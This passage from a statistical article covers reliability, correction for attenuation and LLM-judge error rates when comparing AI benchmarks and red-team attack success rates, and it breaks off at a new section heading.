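Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to make this correction and how to obtain the reliability it requires, according to Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. Spearman's *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things* (1904) treats "accidental deviation" as part of the elementary theory of correlation.

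If two suites measure one property, the true correlation is 1 and the observed correlation should equal √(ρX ρY). This ceiling has the same role as expected agreement did for verdicts. For suites X and Y it is √(0.824 × 0.831), or 0.83, compared with 0.91 if both scorers were perfect. Adding items to the suites raises the ceiling, but adding models only makes the estimate of the lower correlation more precise. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook by G. Udny Yule, notes that "no mere increase in the number of observations" can lessen the gap between the observed and true values.

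Yule's textbook also gives Spearman's original version of the formula, for someone who has measured everything twice. For two suites, that means running each model twice through X (X1 and X2) and twice through Y (Y1 and Y2):

r(true) = (r(X1,Y1) × r(X1,Y2) × r(X2,Y1) × r(X2,Y2))^¼ / √(r(X1,X2) × r(Y1,Y2))

The numerator averages the four correlations between the suites, and the denominator contains each suite's correlation with itself. The formula assumes that the four errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the two true scores.

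That assumption fails if something affects scores on both suites at once, such as a faulty deployment that lowers one model's scores on both. If the noise on the two suites has correlation c, the observed correlation rises by c√((1 − ρX)(1 − ρY)). With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and c = 0.3, the corrected correlation would be too high by about 0.10.

### Estimating reliability

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two reliabilities, and different ways of estimating them capture different kinds of noise. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) makes the same point about questionnaires. Repeating a test, comparing raters and comparing items within one sitting each reveal a different source of error.

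| Method | Noise it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same items again | Random variation in responses and verdicts | The choice of items |
| Have a second judge score the same responses | Differences between judges | The choice of items and variation in responses |
| Split the items into halves | The choice of items, and random variation within a run | Anything that affects a whole run, such as the prompt template |

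Wang calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Rerunning a suite measures only prediction noise. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true/false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. A rerun would reproduce both scores exactly, so the measured noise would be zero. But a new set of 100 questions would shift either score by about five points, so the two-point gap is too small to show which model is better.

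How much of the noise a rerun misses depends on the suite. In comparisons between finished models on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise, so a rerun would typically capture at least 80% of the noise variance. On multiple-choice suites that read off the model's most probable answer, a rerun would capture none of it. If a rerun misses some of the noise, reliability looks too high and the correction is too small, so two suites that measure the same property would appear to measure different ones.

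Splitting the items captures both kinds. The analyst divides suite X at random into two sets of 100 items, scores every model on each set and correlates the two columns. The result is the reliability of a 100-item suite, which would be about 0.70 for X if each model had its own draw of items. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to full length. If one measurement has reliability ρ1, the average of K such measurements has reliability

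ρK = Kρ1 / (1 + (K − 1)ρ1)

With K = 2 this gives 1.40/1.70, or 0.82, as calculated above. Spearman's *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910) has a section on raising reliability by taking more measurements, and William Brown published the formula in the same year. The estimate from a single split depends on which items fall in which half, so it is better to average over many random splits.

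An analyst who has only the published scores may use the binomial formula, π(1 − π)/n, to estimate the sampling variance. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that this estimate can be too low. Repeated evaluations on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents, varied more than binomial sampling predicts. When Buran and Čadek modelled the extra variation, the ranking of the agents barely changed, but they found that standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

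Averaging several runs is often a cheaper way to raise reliability than writing new items. When Wang compared two training runs of a model on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so averaging 36 predictions per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original value. On a suite like MATH500, where the ratio is closer to a half, averaging could not reduce the total below about 45% of its original value.

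Prompt settings are harder to classify because they can be either noise or part of what the suite measures. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, scored small open models on the 2,365 four-option questions in ARC-Easy, a science benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without worked examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Across four benchmarks, they found 16 such reversals, most of which involved the Llama model. Averaging the two settings would have hidden 15 of them by producing a single winner. On ARC-Easy, the Llama model's drop disappeared when they presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation.

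Li and Ni's rule is to decide before the analysis whether differences in setting count as separate measurements or as noise. If a published score names the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", each setting is a separate measurement. If any other wording or order of the answer options would have worked as well, the variation is noise, and the analyst should average over it and count it as error when estimating reliability. Two suites with the same items but different numbers of worked examples could therefore rank models differently.

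None of these methods detects a scorer that consistently favours particular models. The same advantage appears in every run and in both halves, so the methods count it as true spread between the models.

### How uncertain the corrected value is

Suppose two suites correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The ceiling on their correlation is √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75, so the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. They seem to measure mostly, but not exactly, the same thing.

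To get a 95% interval, the analyst applies Fisher's transformation, artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With 20 models, artanh(0.60) = 0.693 and the standard error is 0.243. The limits are 0.218 and 1.169 on the transformed scale, which convert back to correlations of 0.21 and 0.82. Dividing these correlations by the unrounded ceiling, 0.748, gives corrected limits of 0.29 and 1.10.

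| Number of models | 95% interval for the corrected correlation of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.06 to 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.29 to 1.10 |
| 53 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.72 to 0.87 |

With 20 models, the data are compatible with any correlation from weak to perfect. Desai and colleagues' comparison used 53 models, which would not quite be enough to rule out a perfect correlation in this example. An 80% chance of detecting that the true correlation is 0.80 rather than 1 would require about 106 models.

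The table treats the reliabilities as exact, but they are estimates. A split-half reliability of 0.7 has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.88, because it is based on a correlation across only 20 models. Item-level results can narrow the interval to roughly 0.48 to 0.86. Each model's sampling noise can be calculated from its 200 items, so the main remaining uncertainty is in the variance of the 20 observed scores. If both true reliabilities were 0.6, the corrected correlation would be exactly 1.

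These figures also assume that the models are independent draws from some population. Several fine-tuned versions of one base model add less information than the same number of unrelated models, so the intervals should be wider when the sample includes such versions.

### Corrected correlations above 1

Correcting a correlation for noise can produce an estimate above 1, the maximum for a true correlation. When the true value is 1, chance alone should push the estimate above 1 about half the time. The estimate can also exceed 1 because the two suites share noise, which inflates the numerator, or because a reliability estimate is too low.

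Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, assumes that every item reflects the measured property equally well. When items don't, alpha can underestimate reliability, which makes the corrected correlation too high. Rönkkö and Cho simulated three-item scales whose items had very unequal strengths. When the true correlation was 0.70, correcting with alpha gave 0.77 on average, and when it was 1, the average was 1.10. A reliability coefficient that allows unequal items gave 0.70 and 1.00. The problem shrinks as items are added, so it matters more for a short red-team suite than for a benchmark with thousands of questions.

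Much worse errors occur when an estimated reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni's example comes from image classification, where the units are training images instead of models. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and correlated two measures of how hard each image is to learn: the size of the prediction error early in training, and how much the probability of the right class fluctuated during training. Each class had about 500 images, and both measures were averages over two training runs. Spearman's formula returned values above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

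Part of the problem was that both measures came from the same training runs. The measures' errors correlated at 0.28, and in a simulation with two runs, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. When Li and Ni took the two measures from different runs and used all 50,000 pictures, the observed correlation was 0.64 and the corrected value was 0.88.

However, separate runs don't fix the formula in general. Li and Ni prove that its mean squared error is infinite even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs. Separate runs make the numerator independent of the denominator, but the denominator can still be arbitrarily close to zero. The square of the corrected value is r²/(ρX ρY), where ρX and ρY are the estimated reliabilities, and because ρY is below 1, this is at least r²/ρX. Suppose the chance that the estimate of ρX falls in a narrow interval just above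 zero is at least c times the interval's width. Then the average of 1/ρX is at least c times the integral of 1/t from zero to some small value, which is infinite.

This hardly matters for two long benchmarks with reliabilities near 0.9. Li and Ni note that the chance of such an estimate falls exponentially as the number of units grows. Such estimates are a practical danger when there are few models or their scores are close together.

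Their gated correction first tests whether each estimated reliability is significantly above zero at the 10% level. If either fails, the method returns the uncorrected correlation and reports that it made no correction. If both pass, it divides by the upper 90% confidence limits of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, and clips the result to between −1 and 1. The confidence levels are exact only for normally distributed noise, but the result stays within that range whatever the noise distribution.

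Li and Ni simulated the method with three measurements per unit. The first row of the table uses 50 units, a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2 for both variables. Each other row changes one setting. The figures are mean squared errors. Results from Spearman's formula are truncated to the range from −1 to 1.

| Setting | No correction | Spearman's formula | Gated correction | Share declined |
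|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 20 units | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| True correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 500 units | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

With low reliability and few units, the gated method is safe mainly because it leaves the correlation uncorrected. With 500 units it more than halves the error, but most benchmark comparisons include far fewer models. In the row with a true correlation of 0.8, which is closest to comparing two suites that measure nearly the same thing, it barely improves on leaving the correlation uncorrected.

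Dividing by upper limits also pulls the result toward zero. In the example with an observed correlation of 0.60, suppose the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 came from measuring 20 models twice. Both would pass the gate, and their upper limits would be about 0.89 and 0.83, so the gated correction would give 0.70 instead of 0.80. This is a sensible precaution against exaggerating a relationship, but it is a problem for an analyst asking whether two suites are the same, because an estimate that is too low makes them look different.

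Comparing the observed correlation with the ceiling avoids the division. On Fisher's scale, 0.60 is 0.276 below the ceiling of 0.75. That gap is 1.1 standard errors with 20 models and 1.95 with 53, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96. This comparison gives the same result as checking whether the corrected interval includes 1, but an estimated reliability near zero produces a low ceiling instead of an enormous correlation.

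### Testing for a perfect correlation or a high one

Lord (1956; journal version 1957), in *A Significance Test for the Hypothesis That Two Variables Measure the Same Trait*, derived a likelihood-ratio test of whether the corrected correlation is 1. Such a test fits the data once with the true correlation fixed at 1 and once with it free, then checks whether the second fit is better than chance would explain, so it accounts for the uncertainty in the reliabilities. According to TIBCO's *Example 12*, a page of software documentation, Lord's version requires two measurements of each variable with equal variance and equal reliability. Two random halves of a suite, equal in length, should come close to meeting this requirement.

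Healy points out in *On Kristof's Test for a Linear Relation between True Scores of two Measures* that a perfect corrected correlation means the two sets of true scores lie on a straight line. Constant error rates produce such a line. Lord (1971), in *Testing If Two Measuring Procedures Measure the Same Psychological Dimension*, describes a small-sample test of whether two measurements differ only in their errors, origins and units. For a suite, α shifts the origin and J changes the unit.

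The main argument for testing against 1 is that a shared property predicts that value, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. The objection is that the true correlation is almost never exactly 1. Rönkkö and Cho point out that with a large enough sample, the test will reject the hypothesis even when the true correlation is 0.98, although it would be hard to call two such measures distinct. For AI suites, slight differences in a scorer's error rates between models would be enough to cause a rejection.

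Rönkkö and Cho therefore compare the upper end of the correlation's 95% interval with several cut-offs. Their method is meant for researchers who claim that two questionnaires measure different things, and a high correlation counts against that claim.

| Upper limit of the corrected correlation | Rönkkö and Cho's verdict on the claim that the measures are distinct |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No evidence of a problem |
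| 0.8 to 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

The cut-offs come from custom. In the organisational research that Rönkkö and Cho reviewed, researchers nearly always treated correlations above 0.9 as a problem and seldom worried about those below 0.8. Rönkkö and Cho argue that simulations can't supply an ideal cut-off and that each field has to agree on its own. They still consider the test against 1 useful as a first step, because data that can't exclude 1 can't exclude any lower cut-off either.

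In the example with a corrected correlation of 0.80, the verdict would be "severe" with 20 or 53 models, "moderate" with 100 and "marginal" with 500. The estimate is the same each time. The verdict changes because the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the suites differ, and a small sample can't provide enough evidence.

Anyone claiming that two suites measure the same thing should similarly have to show that the lower limit of the interval is above a cut-off such as 0.9. This requires many models when the suites are noisy. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, it would take about 170 models even if the observed correlation equalled its ceiling, whereas 16 would be enough if both reliabilities were 0.95. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.95 takes nearly five times as many items on the first suite and about eight times as many on the second, but writing items or repeating runs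 may be easier than finding 150 more models.

Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* advises reporting a corrected value above 1 as 1.0, but doing so without an interval would make an uninformative result look like proof that the suites are the same. The note also lists cautions by the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, who held that corrected correlations are not suited to hypothesis tests and cannot replace precise measurement. Lord's test and the comparison with the ceiling avoid the first objection because neither treats the corrected value as an ordinary correlation, but the second still applies.

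No cut-off for the correlation can establish by itself whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Rönkkö and Cho describe two thermometers that measure the same temperature, one working only above freezing and the other only below. At least one of them always shows zero, and their readings correlate at only about 0.45. The correlation can be low for the same reason between an easy benchmark on which strong models all score near 100% and a hard one on which weak models all score near zero. The relation between their scores is curved, but the correction assumes a straight line. Rönkkö and Cho also note that biological sex and gender identity are different things even though they can correlate above 0.99. Two suites can likewise correlate highly because generally more capable models do better on both.

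### How the choice of models changes the result

Reliability depends on the models as well as the suite. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.10, the reliabilities of the same suites X and Y would fall to 0.54 and 0.55, and the ceiling on their correlation would fall from 0.83 to 0.54.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied this effect in more than 50 benchmarks. Developers often validate a new benchmark by correlating its scores with those of an established one, which Perlitz and colleagues call benchmark agreement testing. They found that the outcome depends heavily on which models and how many the developers include. The two benchmarks they used to illustrate this, LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, had a Kendall's tau anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99. (Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks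 put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.)

Agreement was also lower among models next to each other in the ranking than among models picked at random, especially in small groups. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three. This pattern would appear if the benchmarks measured different things at the top of the range, or if the true scores there were less spread out. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs reliabilities estimated on the same narrow group of models. If X and Y correlated at 0.54 among similar models, correcting with the full-range reliabilities would give 0.65 and suggest that X and Y measure different properties, while correcting with the narrow group's reliabilities would give 1.

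Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, sampled at random, and reporting agreement for neighbouring groups of 5, 10 and 20 models as well as for the whole range. They cite a benchmark whose developers validated it with six models. An observed correlation of 0.90 across six models has a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.99. Ten models are an improvement, but still far too few to establish that two suites measure the same property, as the interval from −0.06 to 1.19 in the earlier table shows.

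They also advise against fixed thresholds for "high" agreement, partly because different papers apply the same threshold to different statistics. In their data, Pearson's correlation and Kendall's tau differed by a fairly constant amount. For normally distributed scores, tau equals (2/π) arcsin r, where r is Pearson's correlation. The ceiling of 0.83 for X and Y therefore corresponds to a tau of only 0.62, so at that ceiling the suites would meet a threshold of 0.8 on Pearson's correlation but not on tau.

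Instead of using a fixed threshold, one method compares how well a benchmark agrees with a reference to how well other benchmarks agree with it. The reference should be an average over several benchmarks, because results against a single one vary widely. AlpacaEval 2, for instance, agreed well with LMSys Arena but only moderately with MT-Bench, although people regard Arena and MT-Bench as measuring similar abilities. Averaging makes the reference more reliable, but the method doesn't correct for noise in the new benchmark. A short benchmark could show lower agreement than the others because it has fewer items. And if all the benchmarks in the comparison group measured something different from the reference, a new one could pass by agreeing with the reference no worse than they do.

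An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, covered more than 40 benchmarks and also concluded that overlooked choices of method can significantly change the result.

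## Scorers that err more on some models or attacks than on others

Constant error rates keep models in their true order, as the last section showed. But a judge model may misclassify one model's refusals more often than another's, or make more mistakes on responses to one type of attack. A model's score then depends partly on how hard its responses are to judge.

### How unequal errors distort a comparison

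Suppose model m has a true rate of πm, and the scorer's error rates on its responses are αm and βm. Subtracting πm from the model's expected score, πm(1 − βm) + αm(1 − πm), leaves the signed bias:

bm = αm(1 − πm) − βm πm

False positives raise the score and false negatives lower it. The measured difference between models 1 and 2 is the true difference plus b1 − b2, where b1 and b2 are the net amounts these errors add to each model's score.

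If the scorer has the same α and β on both models, the measured difference is J times the true one, so it has the right sign whenever J is positive. If the error rates differ between models, the measured difference can have the opposite sign. In the next table, the true attack success rate is 30% for model 1 and 20% for model 2. Suite X's scorer has its usual error rates on model 1 (α = 0.10, β = 0.20). On model 2, β stays at 0.20 and only α changes.

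| α on model 2 | Score of model 1 | Score of model 2 | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31% | 24% | 7 points |
| 0.19 | 31% | 31% | 0 points |
| 0.25 | 31% | 36% | −5 points |

The true difference is 10 points in every row. The second row hides it, and in the third the safer model looks less safe.

Unequal errors can also create a difference where none exists, even if the scorer is equally accurate on both models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems, each with a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge is right on 80% of each system's responses, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that α is 0.16 and β is 0.24 on the first system, while α is 0.30 and β is 0.10 on the second.

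Most attacks on a well-protected model fail, so differences in the false positive rate α matter more than differences in the false negative rate β. Truong and Koyejo simulate two models that both have a true attack success rate of 15%, with a judge that catches 85% of successful attacks on either. If α is 5% on one model and 15% on the other, their measured success rates are 17% and 25.5%.

### Evidence from red-team suites

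Chouldechova and colleagues collected several reports of judges that err more on some systems than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues often saw both of their judges mark a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely saw this mistake on other models. Mazeika and colleagues found that attack success rates fell as models wrote longer responses. Extra text at the end of a harmful response can hardly make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rates depend on response length. Judge models may also favour their own outputs.

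Error rates can also vary by attack. Some attacks are more likely to produce garbled or invented answers, which common judges tend to mark as successes. In one study, the judge marked responses containing only special tokens as harmful, so the researchers had to filter them out.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also scored their attack with two judges, which ranked two models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. If each judge had a positive J and the same error rates on both models, the two would agree on the order, apart from sampling noise. Unless noise explains the reversal, the judges used different definitions of success or at least one of them had different error rates on the two models.

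Badly chosen prompts have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A judge that counts any answer as a successful attack will give a false positive whenever a model answers a harmless question. Models that refuse such questions get fewer false positives, so they look safer than they are.

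*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods, with human labels for 6,642 responses. In a subset of 2,746, each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Four judge models were on average slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied across combinations of model and attack.

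That result probably exaggerates how often judges misread an ordinary refusal. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful, so StrongREJECT had misjudged every harmless response in the sample. Since judge models share errors, other judges were likely to misjudge those responses too. This selection also prevents the audit from measuring StrongREJECT's false-negative rate.

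*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each published success rate by multiplying it by the share of the judge's positive marks that are correct. This removes the false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed, so the result is π(1 − β) instead of the true rate π, where β is the share of successes missed. Two models with the same true rate would still get different corrected scores if the judge missed a larger share of successes on one of them.

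### One attempt or any of K attempts

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a meaningful comparison requires both measurement validity, which unequal scoring errors violate, and conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the scores estimate are worth comparing. They liken a comparison without conceptual coherence to a medical trial that reports three-year survival under the old treatment and two-year survival under the new one.

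Red-team papers make this mistake when they compare success in one attempt with success in any of K attempts. Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an established one on the same model. Their attack had 392 responses per goal from which to find a success, but the other had only one. If a single attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is

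1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 98%. The higher score may therefore come entirely from the extra attempts.

The two quantities can rank models differently. Suppose model A always fails on 20 of 100 prompts and never on the others, while model B has an independent 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, A fails on 20% of prompts and B on about 10%. With 50 attempts per prompt, A still fails at least once on 20% of prompts, but B does so on over 99%. A suite that allows one attempt would therefore rank B as safer, while a suite that allows 50 would rank A as safer, even if both use the same prompts and a perfect judge.

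Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect when they repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts varied widely. Some settings gave more prompts a small chance of success without raising the average success rate.

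They also tested the unmodified prompts that Chu and colleagues used as a baseline in their review of 17 attack methods. The review allowed each method about 50 attempts per goal but gave the unmodified prompts only one, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 attempts, the unmodified prompts reached 83%. The best attack in the review reached 88%, though the 83% and 88% come from different judges.

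Published averages aren't enough to convert one kind of rate into the other, because the result depends on how the chance of success varies between prompts. The conversion requires the outcome of every attempt. Papers often don't make clear which rate they report. "Top-1", for example, can mean the rate at which any of several attempts on a goal succeeds, or the success rate of the single attack that works best across all goals.

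### False positives over repeated attempts

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses every request and the judge's false-positive rate is 2%. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it marks at least one of 50 refusals as a success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attack that makes 50 attempts at each goal would then have a measured success rate of about 64%, although its true success rate is zero.

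| α per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99% |

Small differences in α between models therefore produce large differences in their scores. If two models never fail and α is 1% on one and 2% on the other, their scores after 50 attempts would be about 24 points apart.

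These figures would be lower if the judge tended to repeat its errors on the same request. If it misread either all 50 refusals of a request or none of them, the rate would stay at 2%. A model's refusals of one request tend to resemble each other, so the true figure is probably between 2% and 64%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false positives built up in this way and inflated the success rates of attacks that rely on many attempts. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.01% per attempt would mark a perfectly safe model as failing on 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each.

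An ordinary audit can't rule out error rates this low. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 50 independent attempts below 5%, α must be no more than about 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 2,900 actual failures and find that the judge marked none of them as successes. It is easier to have people check the responses that the judge marks as successes, since a goal counts as met only if at least one of them is real. This removes the false positives but doesn't recover the successes that the judge missed.

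### Two suites that share a judge

If two suites use the same judge, and the judge tends to wrongly mark a particular model's responses as harmful, that model will score too high on both. This shared bias adds to the covariance of the suites' scores across models and makes their correlation too high.

Suppose suites X and Y both use X's judge, with β = 0.20 on every model. Its false-positive rate varies between models, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and is unrelated to the models' true rates. On both suites, the true rates have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Ignoring a very small term, the covariance of the expected scores is

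0.70² × covariance of the true rates + (1 − 0.30)² × 0.05²

The first 0.70 is the judge's average J. The second term comes from the judge and is positive even if the two properties are unrelated. If each suite has its own judge and the judges' biases are unrelated, the second term drops out of the covariance, but the biases still add to the variance of each suite's scores, which lowers the correlation.

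| True correlation | Observed with a shared judge | Observed with two unrelated judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

These correlations assume unlimited items, so they contain no sampling noise. The correction for attenuation can't remove either distortion, because reliability estimates include any bias tied to a model in the true spread. A shared judge makes suites for different properties look more alike than they are. Two suites that measure the same property but use unrelated judges would correlate at 0.80, and an analyst with enough models would wrongly conclude that they measure different properties.

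Campbell and Fiske's comparison with another trait measured by the same method can help here. A third suite that uses the same judge to measure an unrelated property should have a correlation near zero with X. A correlation of 0.20 would suggest that the judge contributes that much, but the analyst would first have to be sure that the properties are unrelated.

### An audit by prompt condition

A single accuracy figure for a scorer can hide these problems. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied six models' answers to questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists. Each question appeared under six prompt conditions, some of which pressed the model to accept that the thing existed. A response counted as positive if it made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. The scorer combined fixed rules with a judge model for ambiguous responses.

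The reference labels also came from a language model, Mistral Large 3, so the audit measures how much the scorer differs from another automatic rater, which may be wrong too.

In a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 from each of six conditions, the scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916. Its false-positive rate was 2.6% in one condition (1 of 38) and 33.3% in another (7 of 21), and its signed bias ranged from −4.2 to +14.6 points. However, the sample was too small to establish that the false-positive rates differed between conditions (p = 0.105 in a test of whether all six were equal).

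A second audit provides stronger evidence because it compared conditions on the same 300 model-question pairs. Crayton estimated how much each prompt changed the share of unsupported claims, first with the scorer's labels and then with the reference model's labels.

| Comparison | Scorer | Reference model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt expresses certainty, compared with a neutral prompt | +9.3 points | +2.3 points (−3.2 to +7.8) |
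| Prompt also insists that the thing exists, compared with a neutral prompt | +11.3 points | +7.0 points (+2.1 to +11.8) |
| Same insistent prompt, compared with an instruction to assume that the thing exists | −16.3 points | −16.7 points (−22.3 to −11.1) |

The scorer overstated the first effect by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. The effect had looked clear, but after correction it was too small to distinguish from zero. None of the three comparisons changed direction. A second language model, MiniMax M3, labelled the same responses and also put the first effect at 2.3 points. However, the two raters disagreed on 4.75% of all labels, and changing seven of the 600 labels in the first comparison would have reduced the effect to zero.

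Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on the second comparison, using separate error rates for each condition. It reduced the scorer's 11.3-point difference to 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. The audit of 48 responses per condition was far too small for the correction to be useful.

### Reusing one model's error rates for another

To save labels, an analyst may audit the judge on one model's responses and apply the same α and β to another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and assessed whether it led to the right answer. The answer key gave the true results.

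On the biology questions, Gemma was right more often, but the judges were much worse at recognising its correct reasoning. The figures below are for Mistral Large as judge.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| α | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| β | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Score from the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |

The judge's scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind when it was really 4.8 points ahead. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates made this worse. The Rogan–Gladen estimate subtracts the same α from both scores and divides both by the same J, so the corrected difference is

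(p1 − p2) / J

where p1 and p2 are the two models' scores from the judge. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33 points. A correction that uses shared error rates can't reverse the sign of the measured difference as long as J is positive. If the judge has put two models in the wrong order, the correction only enlarges the mistake.

Fiedler compared several estimates of Gemma's lead, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses PPI++, the weighted estimator described earlier.

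| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

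With shared error rates, the estimates from both judges were confident but had the wrong sign. Separate rates avoided this false confidence, but J was so low on Gemma's responses that the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the sign correctly but overestimated the lead, and its intervals excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J, ΔJ, with an interval. On the biology questions this would have given a clear warning, because the intervals for ΔJ excluded zero with both judges. It was less helpful in mathematics. The two models were only 0.3 points apart and the intervals for ΔJ included zero, but the estimates with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

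Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems show why ΔJ isn't enough. J is 0.60 on both, so ΔJ is zero, but correcting both scores with the second system's error rates changes 0.46 to 0.27 and 0.60 to 0.50, which widens a false gap of 14 points to 23. Analysts should therefore compare α and β separately, since a rise in one can offset a fall in the other and leave J unchanged.

### What separate audits cost

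Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting the judge's performance for each target system and attack method. An audit needs enough labels in every combination being compared. Four models and five attack methods make 20 combinations, and labelling 100 successful and 100 failed attacks in each takes 4,000 labels. If only 10% of attacks succeed, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 random responses per combination to find 100 successful attacks, or 20,000 in total. They could read fewer by oversampling responses that the judge marked as successful attacks, provided that the analyst weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

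Detecting moderate differences in error rates takes even more labels. Crayton calculates that an audit needs about 292 true negatives per condition to distinguish a false-positive rate of around 20% from one of around 30%. An audit of 20 conditions would therefore need about 5,840 true negatives.

Auditing each model and each type of attack separately would take fewer labels than auditing every combination. It would work if an attack changed the judge's error rates by the same amount on every model. The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* make that doubtful, because the judges' accuracy depended on the particular combination of model and attack. Fiedler suggests reusing error rates only after an audit has shown that they are stable for a given judge and set of models. A new model therefore needs some labels of its own before anyone can tell whether the old rates apply.

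For a single comparison between two models, reviewers can label both models' responses to the same requests and calculate the difference directly. In Crayton's second audit, 600 labels from one rater were enough to estimate each effect to within about six points without correcting for α or β. The whole audit took 2,400 labels because it covered four conditions and used two raters.

Correlating two suites across many models takes the most labels, because each model's score needs its own correction on each suite. With 200 labels per model and suite, a comparison of 53 models would take 21,200 labels. In the earlier example, a 200-label audit left a standard error of about four points in the corrected score. If the true rates have a standard deviation of ten points, the corrected scores would have a reliability of 0.86.

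Each suite also needs its own audit, even if both use the same judge. If the analyst uses one audit for both, an error in a model's estimated α shifts both of its corrected scores in the same direction, which again makes the correlation too high.

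## What comparisons of existing benchmarks have found

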